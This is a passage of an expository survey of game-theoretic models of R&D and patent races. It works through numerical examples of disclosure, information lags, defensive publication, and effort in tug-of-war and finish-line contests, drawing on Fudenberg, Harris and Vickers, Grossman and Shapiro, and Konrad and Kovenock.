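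*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models a race in which a firm that discloses its first-stage result earns a separate reward for it but also lets its rival start the second stage. A firm that succeeds early discloses, because its rival is unlikely to give up soon and might find the same result and share the reward. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, hoping that its rival will conclude that the first stage is impossible and quit.

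### A breakthrough that shows the task is possible

Even if the method stays secret, the follower learns from news of a breakthrough that the first stage can be done. Fudenberg and colleagues leave out this effect because the firms in their model know the hazard rates from the start. Choi (1991) includes it in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* and finds that a rival's success can encourage the follower as well as discourage it.

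A firm can come to doubt seriously that the first stage is possible. Suppose it initially thinks the stage is equally likely to be impossible or to have a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. After five years of failure, it puts the chance that the stage is possible at 27%, or at 12% if it knows that a rival has also failed for five years. A breakthrough by the rival immediately raises that chance to 100%.

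Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, worked out when the encouragement wins. In their model, firms can pause and resume research, and each pays a cost c per period for a probability p of success, provided that the project is possible at all. After a rival's breakthrough, the follower stays only if the prize is greater than

2c/(p(2 − p)) + 2c/(p(1 − p)).

With a cost of 1 and a success probability of 10% per period, the threshold is about 32.7. The follower quits below it, as in the original example, and works at full intensity above it.

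A slightly larger prize can therefore make a breakthrough less valuable. As the prize passes 32.7, the value of being the leader falls from about 22.7 to 17.2, because the leader now has a competitor. Firms also give up sooner before the breakthrough. They stop when their confidence that the project is possible falls to 58% if the prize is just above the threshold, compared with 44% if it is just below. Dosis and Muthoo suggest that a leader would want to announce its breakthrough quickly when the news would drive out its rival, and hide it when the rival would stay.

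Superconductivity research provides a real example. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller announced that a ceramic material was superconducting at 35 kelvin, a temperature at which physicists had thought superconductivity impossible. Another group then presented a material that worked at around 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists rushed into the field. The announcements did not discourage rivals, but they came with published results, so we cannot tell how much rivals were encouraged by knowing that such materials were possible and how much they were helped by knowing how to make them.

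A follower may also be able to switch technologies instead of quitting or continuing as before. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first search for a better one. In some cases both firms search until one succeeds, and the other then switches to the old technology. Suppose developing the product takes five years on average with the old technology and one year with the new one, which takes another two and a half years to find. A firm with no rival would finish sooner on average by searching. But once a rival has the new technology, a firm that keeps searching wins about one time in seven, compared with one in six if it switches to the old technology.

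### When firms can choose their speed

Fudenberg and colleagues warned that letting firms vary their effort could bring back epsilon-preemption at the start of the first stage. Suppose the firm behind always quits once its rival makes the breakthrough. The breakthrough is then like a patent with a fixed value, 16 in the example, and the first stage is like a one-stage race for it. If close rivals would speed up until they had spent the whole 16, the follower could not expect a profit and would quit before either firm made a breakthrough.

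Whether firms would spend that much depends on how quickly extra effort becomes more expensive. If a firm's yearly cost rises with the square of its hazard rate, with no fixed cost and no discounting, two equal firms racing for a prize of 16 spend about 5.3 in total on average. Each firm's expected profit is also about 5.3, so both have good reason to enter.

Grossman and Shapiro criticised the 1983 model for severely restricting firms' choice of effort. In their model, firms can work at any speed, and extra effort becomes steadily more expensive. If the race is worth entering, both firms enter and compete at least until the first breakthrough. But the model is memoryless within each stage, so a firm cannot have a small lead before the breakthrough. It therefore does not show whether a follower with slightly less experience would stay in the race when both firms can speed up.

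## What rivals can see of each other's progress

When both firms can speed up, a follower may still catch the leader if the leader notices the chase too late to respond. Fudenberg and colleagues built their third model on this idea. In that model, progress involves no luck, and the follower's chance comes from an information lag, a period when a firm cannot see what its rival is doing.

### Three speeds and a delay

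The discovery takes a known number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step, or take two. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm with no rival would always take one step at a time. The firms choose at the same time, and each sees the other's choice only after the period ends. The first to complete all the steps wins the prize. If both finish in the same period, the prize goes to the one with more steps in total, and if their totals are equal, each has an even chance of winning it.

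Suppose the prize is worth 20, and each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. If two firms each have one step left and both go slowly, each expects 9, which is half the prize minus the cost of the step. But either firm could go fast, take more total steps than its rival and win the prize for a net gain of 17. Both therefore go fast, and each expects only 7. Firms that are level further back also go fast until the end, as long as half the prize covers the cost of doing so.

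| Steps left for each firm | Periods needed at the fast pace | Each firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 1 |

With seven steps left, running fast to the end would cost each firm 12 for an even chance of winning 20.

Proposition 3 describes what happens in every subgame-perfect equilibrium:

- A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader finishes at the slow pace.
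- If the follower is one step behind and the finish is near enough, it chooses at random between quitting and running fast. The leader chooses at random between the slow pace and the fast one.
- Level firms both run fast if the finish is near enough. Otherwise they choose their pace at random.

### One step behind

To see why the firms choose at random, suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. The follower can win only by finishing in the same period as a slow leader and winning the tie. The table gives the leader's expected gain first and the follower's second.

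| | Follower quits | Follower runs fast |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes slowly | 19 and 0 | 9 and 7 |
| Leader runs fast | 17 and 0 | 17 and −3 |

If the leader knew that the follower would quit, it would go slowly, which would give the follower a reason to chase. But if the leader knew that the follower would chase, it would run fast, and the follower should then quit. Both firms therefore need to be unpredictable.

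In equilibrium, each firm's probabilities give the other the same expected payoff from either of its two options. Let p be the probability that the leader goes slowly. The follower expects 10p − 3 from chasing and 0 from quitting, so p is 0.3 and the leader hurries with probability 0.7. Let q be the probability that the follower quits. The leader expects 17 from hurrying and 19q + 9(1 − q) from going slowly, so q is 0.8 and the follower chases with probability 0.2.

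The follower wins only 3% of the time, because to win it has to chase while the leader is going slowly and then win the tie. Its expected gain is zero. Even so, the possibility of a chase reduces the leader's expected gain from 19 to 17.

The same method gives the probabilities further from the finish.

| Steps left for the leader | Steps left for the follower | Chance that the leader hurries | Chance that the follower chases |
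|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

When the leader has six steps left, a successful chase would bring the firms level with five steps to go. That position is worth 1 and the chase costs 3, so the follower quits. A follower two steps behind has even less reason to continue, however far away the finish is. It can gain at most one step on a moving leader in one period, which would leave it one step behind, in a position worth nothing.

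This close to the finish, a follower that gives chase can also do no better than draw level, because both firms then run fast to the end. Only level firms further from the finish choose their pace at random, so one of them can pull ahead. With a prize of 19 and seven steps left, each firm runs fast about 80% of the time, goes slowly 12% of the time and otherwise stands still. Each expects to gain nothing, although a firm on its own would gain 12. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that early competition between level firms uses up, on average, the profit a monopolist would have made.

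They also say that a larger prize makes the follower try harder and overtaking more likely. In the example, raising the prize from 20 to 26 does mean that a follower one step behind may chase when the leader has as many as seven steps left, instead of five. But when the leader has one step left, the larger prize lowers the chance of a chase from 0.20 to 0.15. A leader with more to lose will hurry at a lower risk of being chased, so the follower can chase less often and still keep the leader uncertain.

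### What a shorter lag does

Suppose each period is a month, and the firms now find out what their rivals are doing every half month. In each half month, a firm can take half a step at a cost of 0.5 or a whole step at a cost of 1.5, so its speed and costs per month are unchanged.

A follower running fast against a slow leader now gains only half a step before the leader notices. If it started a whole step behind, it is still behind at that point, and the leader can speed up and stay ahead. The follower therefore quits at a distance where it might previously have chased. If it is half a step behind and the leader has half a step left, it chases with probability 0.1, and the leader hurries with probability 0.85. The follower's chance of winning is then less than 1%.

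Each further cut in the lag reduces the lead needed to make the follower quit. If the firms could see each other's work daily, a lead of more than one day's work at the slow pace would be enough. As the lag approaches zero, so does the lead needed, and the result is epsilon-preemption, where firms would compete only if they were exactly level.

The result that the follower's expected gain is zero is less general, because Fudenberg and colleagues expect that a follower could profit if discovery is uncertain enough and the lag is long enough. They say that adding random discovery would not change their main results, but they do not work out that version.

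### Progress that stays secret

In that model, each firm eventually learns everything its rival has done, but real firms can often hide their results until they apply for a patent. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's 2011 model, each firm knows how much its rival spends on research but not what the research has produced. Improvements arrive at random and vary in size. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and the firm that patents first does better.

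The firms therefore have to decide when to patent, not whether to quit. Waiting may lead to a better invention, but the rival may patent first. In equilibrium, each firm patents once the value of its invention passes a threshold that falls over time.

Suppose each firm makes an average of one improvement a year, and each improvement adds an average of 10 to the value of its invention. Research costs 2 a year, the discount rate is 20% a year, and only the first firm to patent gets anything. (Inventions can grow in value without limit here, which the published conditions rule out, but the reasoning is the same.) After costs, another year's research is worth an average of 10 − 2 = 8. A firm with no rival would wait to patent until its invention was worth 40, when a year's delay would cost 20% of 40, or 8.

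A firm with a rival also risks losing the whole value x of its invention. That risk depends on how long the race has lasted.

- **At the start**, the rival has nothing, so it will patent soon only if a single improvement takes it past the threshold. If the sizes of improvements follow an exponential distribution, the threshold solves 8 = x(0.2 + e^(−x/10)), which gives about 34.5.
- **After a long time**, the rival has probably made a lot of progress. Since it has not patented, it is likely to be just below the threshold, where any improvement would make it patent. The threshold then solves 8 = x(0.2 + 1), which gives about 6.7.

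A firm that hears nothing from its rival becomes more worried, and more willing to patent a modest invention.

If the firms could see each other's progress, each would be willing to patent early to get in first, even without years of silence from its rival. Knowing this, the other would patent earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani proved that, under their conditions, the race then ends by the time the two firms' combined progress passes twice the long-run threshold, or about 13.3 in the example. Races are therefore longer on average when progress is secret, and the winning invention tends to be better.

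Hopenhayn and Squintani later tried to measure how much is lost when firms patent too early. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (2016), they studied races in which firms cannot see each other's breakthroughs and an invention keeps improving after the breakthrough. They fitted their model to data on American seed breeding in the late 1980s. In the fitted model, the research time that would be best for society is 43% longer than the time firms take, and the seeds firms patent are worth 62% as much as the best ones would be. These numbers depend on how quickly a new seed gains value with further research. They could not observe this, so they chose values that roughly matched the industry's research times and returns.

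### A leader that publishes to make its rival quit

A leader may have reason to reveal its progress if its rival doubts that the leader is still in the race. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, studied a leader that has finished the research phase and must decide whether to pay for development. The follower has not finished its research and cannot see whether the leader is continuing, but it can see anything the leader publishes.

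Each firm's research produces a result whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Development costs c and turns a result of quality x into a product whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between x and 1. If both firms develop products, competition leaves each with a fraction α of its product's value. The leader can either publish its true result, at a very small cost, or publish nothing. If it publishes, a follower with a worse result can close a fraction s of the gap.

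Publishing convinces the follower that the leader is continuing, because a leader about to stop would have no reason to pay even a small cost to publish. It also gives the follower useful knowledge.

Suppose c is 0.6, α is 0.8 and s is 0.5. A follower will develop any result better than 0.2 if it knows the leader has stopped, but it needs a result better than 0.5 if it knows the leader is continuing. Publication can therefore drive out followers with middling results, but a very good published result might improve a follower's own result enough to keep it in the race.

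In equilibrium, the leader abandons results below 1/3, publishes and develops those between 1/3 and 2/3, and develops better ones in secret. If the leader publishes nothing, the follower thinks the leader is equally likely to have stopped or to have a result above 2/3. The follower then continues if its own result is above 1/3.

| Leader's result | Chance that the follower stays if the leader publishes | Chance that the follower stays if the leader is silent | What the leader does |
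|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 67% | Stops |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | Publishes and continues |
| 0.9 | 90% | 67% | Continues in secret |

Whether the leader publishes depends heavily on how useful the result is to the follower. If the follower could close only a third of the gap instead of half, the leader would publish every result that it went on to develop.

Whether the leader publishes also depends on the costs of development and competition. If development is cheap enough, publishing cannot make the follower quit, so the leader publishes nothing. If development is so expensive that no follower could profit against a continuing leader, publishing always makes the follower quit. For example, when c is 0.6 and α is 0.55, the leader publishes every result it develops, no matter how useful it would be to a rival.

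When competition is strong, a leader can deter followers without publishing its results. If c is 0.3 and α is 0.4, the leader always continues, even with a poor result, because the prospect of competition drives out half of all followers. The follower knows the leader will continue, so the leader gains nothing by publishing. In Song and Zhao's model, by contrast, silence deters the follower by making it doubt that the first stage is possible.

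Gill suggests that Boeing may have been trying to deter rivals when it announced a new airliner in 2002, about six years before it was due to enter service. In 2003 Boeing emphasised its commitment to the project and released details of the materials. Early announcements are also common in software. In a study Gill cites, 60% of 123 important products announced between 1985 and 1995 reached the market at least six months later. Neither example proves an intention to deter rivals, since companies also announce products early to persuade customers to wait. Many announcements also lack the verifiable detail that Gill's model requires.

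Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) apply a similar idea to patents in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*. In their model, a leader announces a pending patent application to influence the follower's research and market behaviour.

### A follower that moves the finish line

Followers can also publish their work to try to stop a leader from getting a patent. A patent office refuses a patent if the invention is not new or would be obvious given the *prior art*, meaning what is already publicly known. In *Publish or Perish*, Parchomovsky (2000) gives the example of a firm with a computer chip 10% faster than any on the market. The chip could qualify for a patent, but if a rival publishes its own design first, the chip may no longer count as enough of an advance.

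Bar (2006), in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, modeled this tactic in a multistage race. A firm wins by getting a set number of steps beyond the prior art. Firms can see each other's progress, and anything either firm publishes becomes part of the prior art. Bar found that a firm publishes when it is behind and its rival is close to winning. Publication sets both firms back, but it gives the follower a chance to catch up.

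A follower can gain by setting both firms back equally. Suppose a patent requires three steps beyond the prior art, and the leader has taken two and the follower one. The two firms are equally likely to complete the next step. If the follower publishes its step, the leader learns nothing new, but both firms now need one more step than before.

| | Steps the leader needs | Steps the follower needs | Follower's chance of winning | Average number of steps until someone wins |
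|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without publication | 1 | 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| With publication | 2 | 3 | 31% | 3.1 |

The follower is still one step behind, but a longer race gives it more time to catch up through luck. However, the race lasts about twice as long, so the follower has to spend more on research and wait longer for a prize it will probably not win. This helps explain why Bar found that patient firms are more likely to publish. Firms with a higher chance of success are also more likely to publish. The delay hurts the leader too, so a leader that could negotiate with the follower might pay it not to publish.

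Companies often publish inventions to block patents. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, including some at most of the industrial companies in Germany's main share index. They found that 70% of the companies in their sample published defensively, for up to a third of their inventions. We can't infer from this how often the companies were trailing in a race, and market leaders use the tactic too. Gill reports a calculation that one in six of the patents IBM received between 1996 and 2001 cited disclosures from IBM's own technical journal.

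### Whether openness keeps a race close

The effect of openness depends mainly on whether the follower can use what becomes public. In the information-lag model, seeing the leader's work does not shorten the follower's own, but the leader can use what it sees of the follower's progress to decide when to speed up. Greater openness therefore helps the leader and ends the contest sooner in this model.

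Suppose the prize is 20, the leader is six steps from the finish and the follower is seven. Normally the follower would quit and the leader would gain 14. If the follower could copy the leader's extra step as soon as it saw it, but could copy only once, the firms would be level. Both would then run fast to the end, and each would expect to gain 1. But if firms could always copy each other, perhaps neither would want to pay for the next step, just as a breakthrough that is certain to leak can prevent a race from starting.

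In Gill's model, publishing a result can both discourage the follower and help it, so a leader that can choose what to reveal will publish results that discourage more than they help. In Bar's model, the follower publishes its own results to make the leader's task harder. This works because the progress needed to win depends on what is already public. It would not work if the prize went to the first firm to reach a fixed technical goal.

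## How a lead changes effort in a tug-of-war and in a race to a finish line

In most of the models so far, a follower either carries on or quits, but a real firm can also raise or cut its research spending. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies how hard each firm works as the gap between them changes. In its model, firms see at once when a rival completes a stage, can choose any level of effort, and need luck as well as effort to complete a stage.

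They studied two contests. In a *tug-of-war*, the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead of the other. In a race to a finish line, it goes to the first firm to complete a set number of stages. They showed that the leader in a tug-of-war works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. They could show this for the race only under certain conditions. Vickers had already solved examples of both contests in his thesis, using one particular cost of effort, and his solutions show how large the effects can be.

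### Solving the tug-of-war

Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of V, and the first to get N stages ahead wins it. A firm that exerts effort x completes its current stage at a hazard rate of x and pays ½x² per unit of time. There is no discounting. Past effort on an unfinished stage doesn't make a firm any more likely to finish it, so only the gap between the firms matters, and neither has a reason to change its effort until one of them completes a stage.

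Let Qₙ be the value of being n stages ahead, where a negative n means being behind. The firm in this position works at xₙ and its rival at x₋ₙ. The firm moves up to Qₙ₊₁ if it completes the next stage first and down to Qₙ₋₁ if its rival does, so

Qₙ = (xₙQₙ₊₁ + x₋ₙQₙ₋₁ − ½xₙ²) / (xₙ + x₋ₙ).

The solution takes five steps.

1. The firm chooses the effort that makes Qₙ as large as possible, which gives xₙ = Qₙ₊₁ − Qₙ. Its effort equals the value that one more stage would add to its position.
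2. Putting this back into the equation for Qₙ gives ½xₙ² = x₋ₙxₙ₋₁.
3. If the firms are level, n is 0 and ½x₀² = x₀x₋₁. A firm one stage behind therefore works half as hard as a level firm.
4. If n is 1, ½x₁² = x₋₁x₀, which equals ½x₀². A firm one stage ahead therefore works exactly as hard as a level firm.
5. Repeating this for larger gaps gives xₙ = x₀ × 2^(−n(n−1)/2).

The ratio xₙ/x₋ₙ is 2^n, so a leader n stages ahead works 2^n times as hard as the follower and therefore completes the next stage first with probability 2^n/(1 + 2^n). This probability is 67% for a lead of one stage, 80% for two and 89% for three.

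Each effort equals the difference in value between one position and the next, so all the efforts add up to V, the difference in value between winning and losing. In a long contest they add up to about 3.283 times x₀, so x₀ is about 0.305V. The table gives the results for a prize of 1.

| Position | Value of the position | Effort | Chance of completing the next stage first | Chance of winning the prize |
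|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ahead | 0.957 | 0.038 | 89% | 99.5% |
| Two ahead | 0.805 | 0.152 | 80% | 96% |
| One ahead | 0.500 | 0.305 | 67% | 80% |
| Level | 0.195 | 0.305 | 50% | 50% |
| One behind | 0.043 | 0.152 | 33% | 20% |
| Two behind | 0.005 | 0.038 | 20% | 4% |
| Three behind | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 11% | 0.5% |

### From the next stage to the prize

The last column follows from the one before it. A leader that is n stages ahead is 2^n times as likely to gain a stage as to lose one. Its present chance of winning the prize is the average of its chances after those two events, weighted by their probabilities. Gaining a stage therefore raises its chance by only 1/2^n as much as losing one would lower it.

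Suppose that moving from level to one ahead adds d to a firm's chance of winning. Moving from one ahead to two then adds half as much, or d/2. The next stage adds a quarter of that, or d/8, and the one after it an eighth of that, or d/64. In a long contest, these gains together must take the firm from 50% to 100%:

d × (1 + 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) = 1.642d = 0.5.

So d is 0.305. A firm one stage ahead wins 80% of the time, and a firm two stages ahead wins 96%.

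Most of that advantage comes from the difference in effort. If two firms always worked equally hard and the prize went to the first to get ten stages ahead, a firm one stage ahead would win only 55% of the time. With the efforts in the table, it wins 80% of the time.

This is *increasing dominance* within a single race, meaning that the leader invests more than the follower, so the gap tends to grow. But a follower one stage behind still completes the next stage first one time in three.

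The contest also slows down as the gap grows. The next stage takes 1.6 units of time on average to complete when the firms are level, 5.3 when they are two stages apart, and 23 when they are three apart. The follower works less because it has little hope, and the leader can work less because the follower does. The leader has no other reason to hurry, because the model leaves out discounting. A stage costs x/2 on average, so a lone firm would go as slowly as it could. A leader that discounted the future would slow down less.

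Smaller stages make a given lead more decisive. Suppose a firm needs a lead of five years' work to win and is one year ahead. If each stage is a year's work, the firm is one stage ahead and wins about 80% of the time. If each stage is three months' work, it is four stages ahead and wins more than 99.9% of the time. Vickers points out that as stages shrink, both firms' efforts at any given lead fall towards zero, so the contest approaches a monopoly. This resembles epsilon-preemption, except that the follower always makes some effort.

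The exact figures depend on the quadratic cost. If the cost of effort rises with its cube instead, the cost of extra speed climbs faster and the firms' efforts stay closer together. A firm one stage ahead then completes the next stage first 57% of the time, instead of 67%. It works about 7% harder than when the firms were level, although their combined effort is still highest when they are level. If the cost rises with effort to the power of 1.5, the leader completes the next stage first 81% of the time.

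### A race to a fixed number of stages

Vickers acknowledged that few real competitions are tugs-of-war. A firm developing a drug or a chip usually has to reach a certain point, regardless of its rival's progress. His second model therefore gives the prize to the first firm to complete a set number of stages, and keeps the same costs and the same kind of luck. The gap between the firms no longer fully describes the race, because a lead of one stage matters more near the finish.

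Let Q(m, n) be a firm's value when it has m stages left and its rival has n, and let x(m, n) be its effort. As before, effort equals the value of completing one more stage, so x(m, n) = Q(m − 1, n) − Q(m, n). The prize is 1, so Q is 1 for a firm that has finished and 0 for a firm whose rival has finished.

The solution works backwards from the finish. If each firm has one stage left, both work at the same effort x, and the position is worth 1 − x to each. It is also worth half the prize minus half the average spending of the two firms combined. In symbols,

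1 − x = (x − ½x²)/2x, which gives x = 2/3.

Each firm works at 0.667 and expects to gain 0.333.

Now suppose the leader has one stage left and the follower has two. If the leader works at b and the follower at a, the same reasoning gives two equations:

a(2/3 − b) = ½b² and b(1/3 − a) = ½a².

The solution is b of about 0.38 and a of about 0.25. With these values, the same method solves the position in which both firms have two stages left. Vickers calculated the following efforts.

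| Stages the firm has left | Effort if the rival has 1 stage left | Effort if the rival has 2 stages left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 |

(Solving the equations more precisely gives 0.379 for the leader and 0.251 for the follower.)

The leader with one stage left completes it before the follower completes its own with probability 0.378/(0.378 + 0.250), or 60%. Otherwise the follower draws level and each firm has an even chance. The leader's overall chance of winning is therefore

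0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80.

This is the same 80% as in the tug-of-war, but much less of it comes from the leader working harder. If both firms worked equally hard, the leader would still win 75% of the time, because the follower would have to complete two stages before the leader completed one. The difference in effort accounts for more of the leader's advantage further from the finish. A leader with two stages left against a rival with three wins about 78% of the time, compared with 69% if both worked equally hard.

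In the three-stage race, a leader's effort can also depend more on how close its rival is than on how close the finish is. A leader with two stages left exerts effort of about 0.31 if the follower has three left. After completing one more stage, the leader is nearer the prize but also two stages ahead, and its effort drops to about 0.17. The follower's effort falls from 0.19 to 0.07.

### Why effort peaks when the firms are level

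In both contests, a firm's effort equals what it would gain by completing the next stage. When a firm and its rival each have one stage left, finishing raises the value of the firm's position from 0.33 to 1, a gain of 0.67. When the rival has two stages left, the firm's position is already worth 0.62, so finishing adds only 0.38. The firm therefore works less when it is ahead than when it is tied, because it already expects to win.

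A follower with two stages left would raise the value of its position from 0.08 to 0.33 by drawing level. It would then have an even chance of winning a prize of 1, but it would also have to spend heavily on research to compete in the final stage. That future spending makes catching up worth less to the follower, and the resulting fall in its effort is called the *discouragement effect*.

Rivalry amplifies these differences. When one firm speeds up, the other has more to lose by waiting, so it speeds up too. When the follower slows down, the leader is less likely to be overtaken and can also slow down. In other models, covered later, the follower has reasons to work harder than the leader.

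A discouraged follower, unlike one that has quit, can still win. It does so about 20% of the time when it is one stage behind, so the leader cannot behave like a monopolist. If the follower in the two-stage race draws level, its effort rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the leader's rises from 0.38 to 0.67. A lucky breakthrough by the follower therefore leads to the most intense part of the race, which does not occur if the follower has already quit.

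The follower never quits in these examples because a little effort costs almost nothing and even a firm far behind has something to gain from completing a stage. An effort of 0.01, for instance, costs 0.00005 per unit of time.

### When a discouraged follower quits

A firm doing research usually pays a running cost, such as rent or the salaries of a minimum staff, however slowly it works. Grossman and Shapiro include such a cost in their two-stage race. Adding one to Vickers's two-stage example shows how discouragement can lead a firm to quit.

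If the running cost is f per unit of time, completing a stage at speed x costs (f + ½x²)/x on average. This average cost is lowest at x = √(2f), where it also equals √(2f). The follower stays in the race only if drawing level is worth more than √(2f).

| Running cost per unit of time | Lowest average cost of a stage | Value of drawing level | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | Works at 0.25 |
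| 0.04 | 0.283 | 0.295 | Works at 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.316 | 0.287 | Quits |

A running cost of 0.04 makes the follower work faster than it would with no running cost, because going slowly means paying that cost for longer. A slightly higher cost makes it quit. It never keeps a token programme going, as a follower without running costs would. Even a running cost of 0.05 is small compared with the 0.22 per unit of time that each level firm would spend on the final stage if there were no running costs.

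Grossman and Shapiro proved several of Vickers's findings for a much wider range of effort costs. In their model, the leader always works harder than a follower that stays in the race, and both increase their effort if the follower catches up. Competition is more intense when both firms are in the second stage than when both are in the first.

The effect of the first breakthrough on effort is less certain. Being nearer the prize encourages the leader to speed up if it discounts the future, but facing a weaker rival encourages it to slow down. The follower has less to gain from its own breakthrough, but might speed up in response to a faster leader. Grossman and Shapiro found theoretical examples in which either firm speeds up or slows down.

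They therefore ran simulations with a wide range of prizes, discount rates and costs. In most simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up after its breakthrough. The follower usually slowed down and never sped up. In Vickers's two-stage race, the leader's effort also rises slightly after a breakthrough, from 0.359 to 0.378, while the follower's falls to 0.250. To make the follower speed up, Grossman and Shapiro had to construct a special case with no discounting and only two possible speeds, the slower of which was free.

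In the simulations, the follower was most likely to quit if running costs were high, the prize was small, the discount rate was high or extra effort quickly became expensive. Even after the follower quit, the leader sped up if the discount rate was high, because finishing sooner was then worth more than the saving from working slowly.

In Lippman and McCardle's model, the follower also quits if it falls far enough behind. But it can fall behind through a run of bad luck in learning, whereas Grossman and Shapiro's follower falls behind only when its rival completes a stage. The follower may keep trying for a while in either model, but only Harris and Vickers's follower keeps trying no matter how far behind it is.

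### A tug-of-war without luck

In these models, the follower keeps trying because, with luck, even a modest effort might produce the next breakthrough. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) removes this element of luck. Each stage is a separate battle, an *all-pay auction*, in which both firms choose their efforts at the same time, both pay for them, and the firm that makes the greater effort always wins.

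As in the single-bid contests described earlier, the firms have to choose their efforts at random. If winning a battle is worth z to one firm and a smaller amount w to the other, the first expects to gain z − w and the second expects to gain nothing, although the second still wins with probability w/(2z).

Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to get three battles ahead. A gain that comes one battle later is worth 90% as much to each firm. If the firms are level, the winner of the next battle can then win the prize unopposed. Winning that battle is therefore worth 72.9 now, and each firm chooses an effort at random between 0 and 72.9. Their efforts total 72.9 on average, so neither expects a profit.

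The loser then makes no further effort. Winning the next battle would at best bring it level, and a level position is worth nothing because the firms would spend everything they could gain on fighting over it. In Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war, by contrast, luck makes small differences in effort less decisive, so level firms do not compete away the whole prize. A level position is worth 0.195 of the prize, which gives the follower a reason to try to draw level again.

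If the firms value the prize differently, they fight in at most two neighbouring positions, which Konrad and Kovenock call *tipping states*. For example, if firm A values the prize at 100 and firm B at 90, the tipping states are the level position and the one where B is one battle ahead.

| Position | Value to A of winning the battle | Value to B of winning the battle | A's chance of winning the battle |
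|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 72.9 | 34.5 | 76% |
| B one ahead | 34.5 | 72.9 | 24% |

If A wins the battle from the level position, B gives up and A takes the prize without another battle. If B wins, B becomes the favourite, and A gives up if B wins the next battle too. If A wins that second battle instead, they are level again. Starting level, A wins the prize about 81% of the time, although A values the prize only 11% more than B does.

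When the firms are more patient, the difference in how much they value the prize matters more and the lead matters less. If a gain one battle later is worth 99% as much to each firm, instead of 90%, delay matters too little for B's lead to make up for the smaller value B puts on the prize. A wins without a fight if the firms start level or B is one battle ahead. B fights only when it is two ahead and needs one more victory, and A still wins that battle 53% of the time.

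The pattern changes if the final loser suffers a penalty, as in an earlier model by McAfee that Konrad and Kovenock contrast with their own. A contestant near defeat then fights hard to postpone the loss, even with no prospect of recovering. In a patent race, this could describe a firm that expects to go bankrupt when its rival succeeds.

### Prizes along the way

Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, applied the same kind of battle to a race to a fixed number of victories, without discounting. If two firms value the prize equally and start level, the first battle again decides the race. In a first-to-three race for a prize of 100, the firms spend a combined average of 100 in the first battle, and its winner wins the next two unopposed.

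If the firms value the prize differently, the favourite may be the one that still needs more victories. Suppose A values the prize at 200 and needs four victories, while B values it at 100 and needs three. A then wins unopposed. The general condition for this is n × W ≤ (m − 1) × V, where A needs n victories and values the prize at V, and B needs m victories and values it at W. In this example, both sides equal 400.

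Small differences in value can also lead to very large losses, but only rarely. If A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 99 in a first-to-three race, each firm could spend as much as 297 in total if the race goes to a deciding fifth battle. Neither would be making a mistake at any point, because the money it has already spent is gone whether or not it continues. But if B wins the first battle, A has only about a 1% chance of winning the second, so very few races reach one victory each. On average, the two firms together never spend more than the prize is worth to A.

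The follower behaves differently if every battle has a small prize of its own. In research, the prize could be a result that helps with other products or reduces production costs. Suppose both firms value the final prize at 100 and each battle's prize at 10.

| Gap between the firms | Value of the battle to the leader | Value of the battle to the follower | Follower's chance of winning the battle | Average combined spending |
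|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 | 50% | 110 |
| One victory | 110 | 10 | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| Two victories or more | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |

A follower that is one victory behind is in the worst position to win the next battle. If it wins, it gains the battle's prize of 10, and drawing level is worth nothing more to it, while the leader loses a position worth 100. The leader therefore fights much harder. If the leader is two or more victories ahead, it would still be ahead after losing a battle and almost certain to win the final prize. Both firms are then fighting only for the 10, so the follower has an even chance of winning the battle.

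This is the opposite of Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war, where a follower's chance of winning the next stage falls as the gap grows. It also means that a follower's activity is a poor guide to its prospects, because in this model a distant follower may exert as much effort as the leader, and win as many battles, while posing little threat to it.

Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a firm far behind may still have a considerable chance of winning the final prize. However, in this example, a firm that loses the first two battles of a first-to-three race has only about a 1% chance of winning the race. It has an even chance of narrowing the gap to one victory, but must then win a battle in which the leader has far more at stake. A first-to-five race gives it more attempts and raises its chance to 2.6%. Larger battle prizes help more, raising its chance in a first-to-three race to about 6% if each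 battle is worth as much as the final prize.

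## When the follower tries harder or takes more risk

In a race with stages, a follower's next success at best brings it level, while the leader's may win the prize. This is one reason the follower works less, but it doesn't apply if research has no stages and either firm could make the discovery at any moment. In a race of that kind, Doraszelski found that the follower often works harder than the leader. In other models, firms choose between safe and risky research, and a follower may gamble on a method that a firm with no rival would reject.

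### Past work that still pays off

In Doraszelski's hazard rate, λu + γz^ψ, current effort u and the stock of knowledge z contribute separately to the chance of success. A firm with enough knowledge could therefore make the discovery even if it stopped working. The stock changes at the rate

dz/dt = u − δz.

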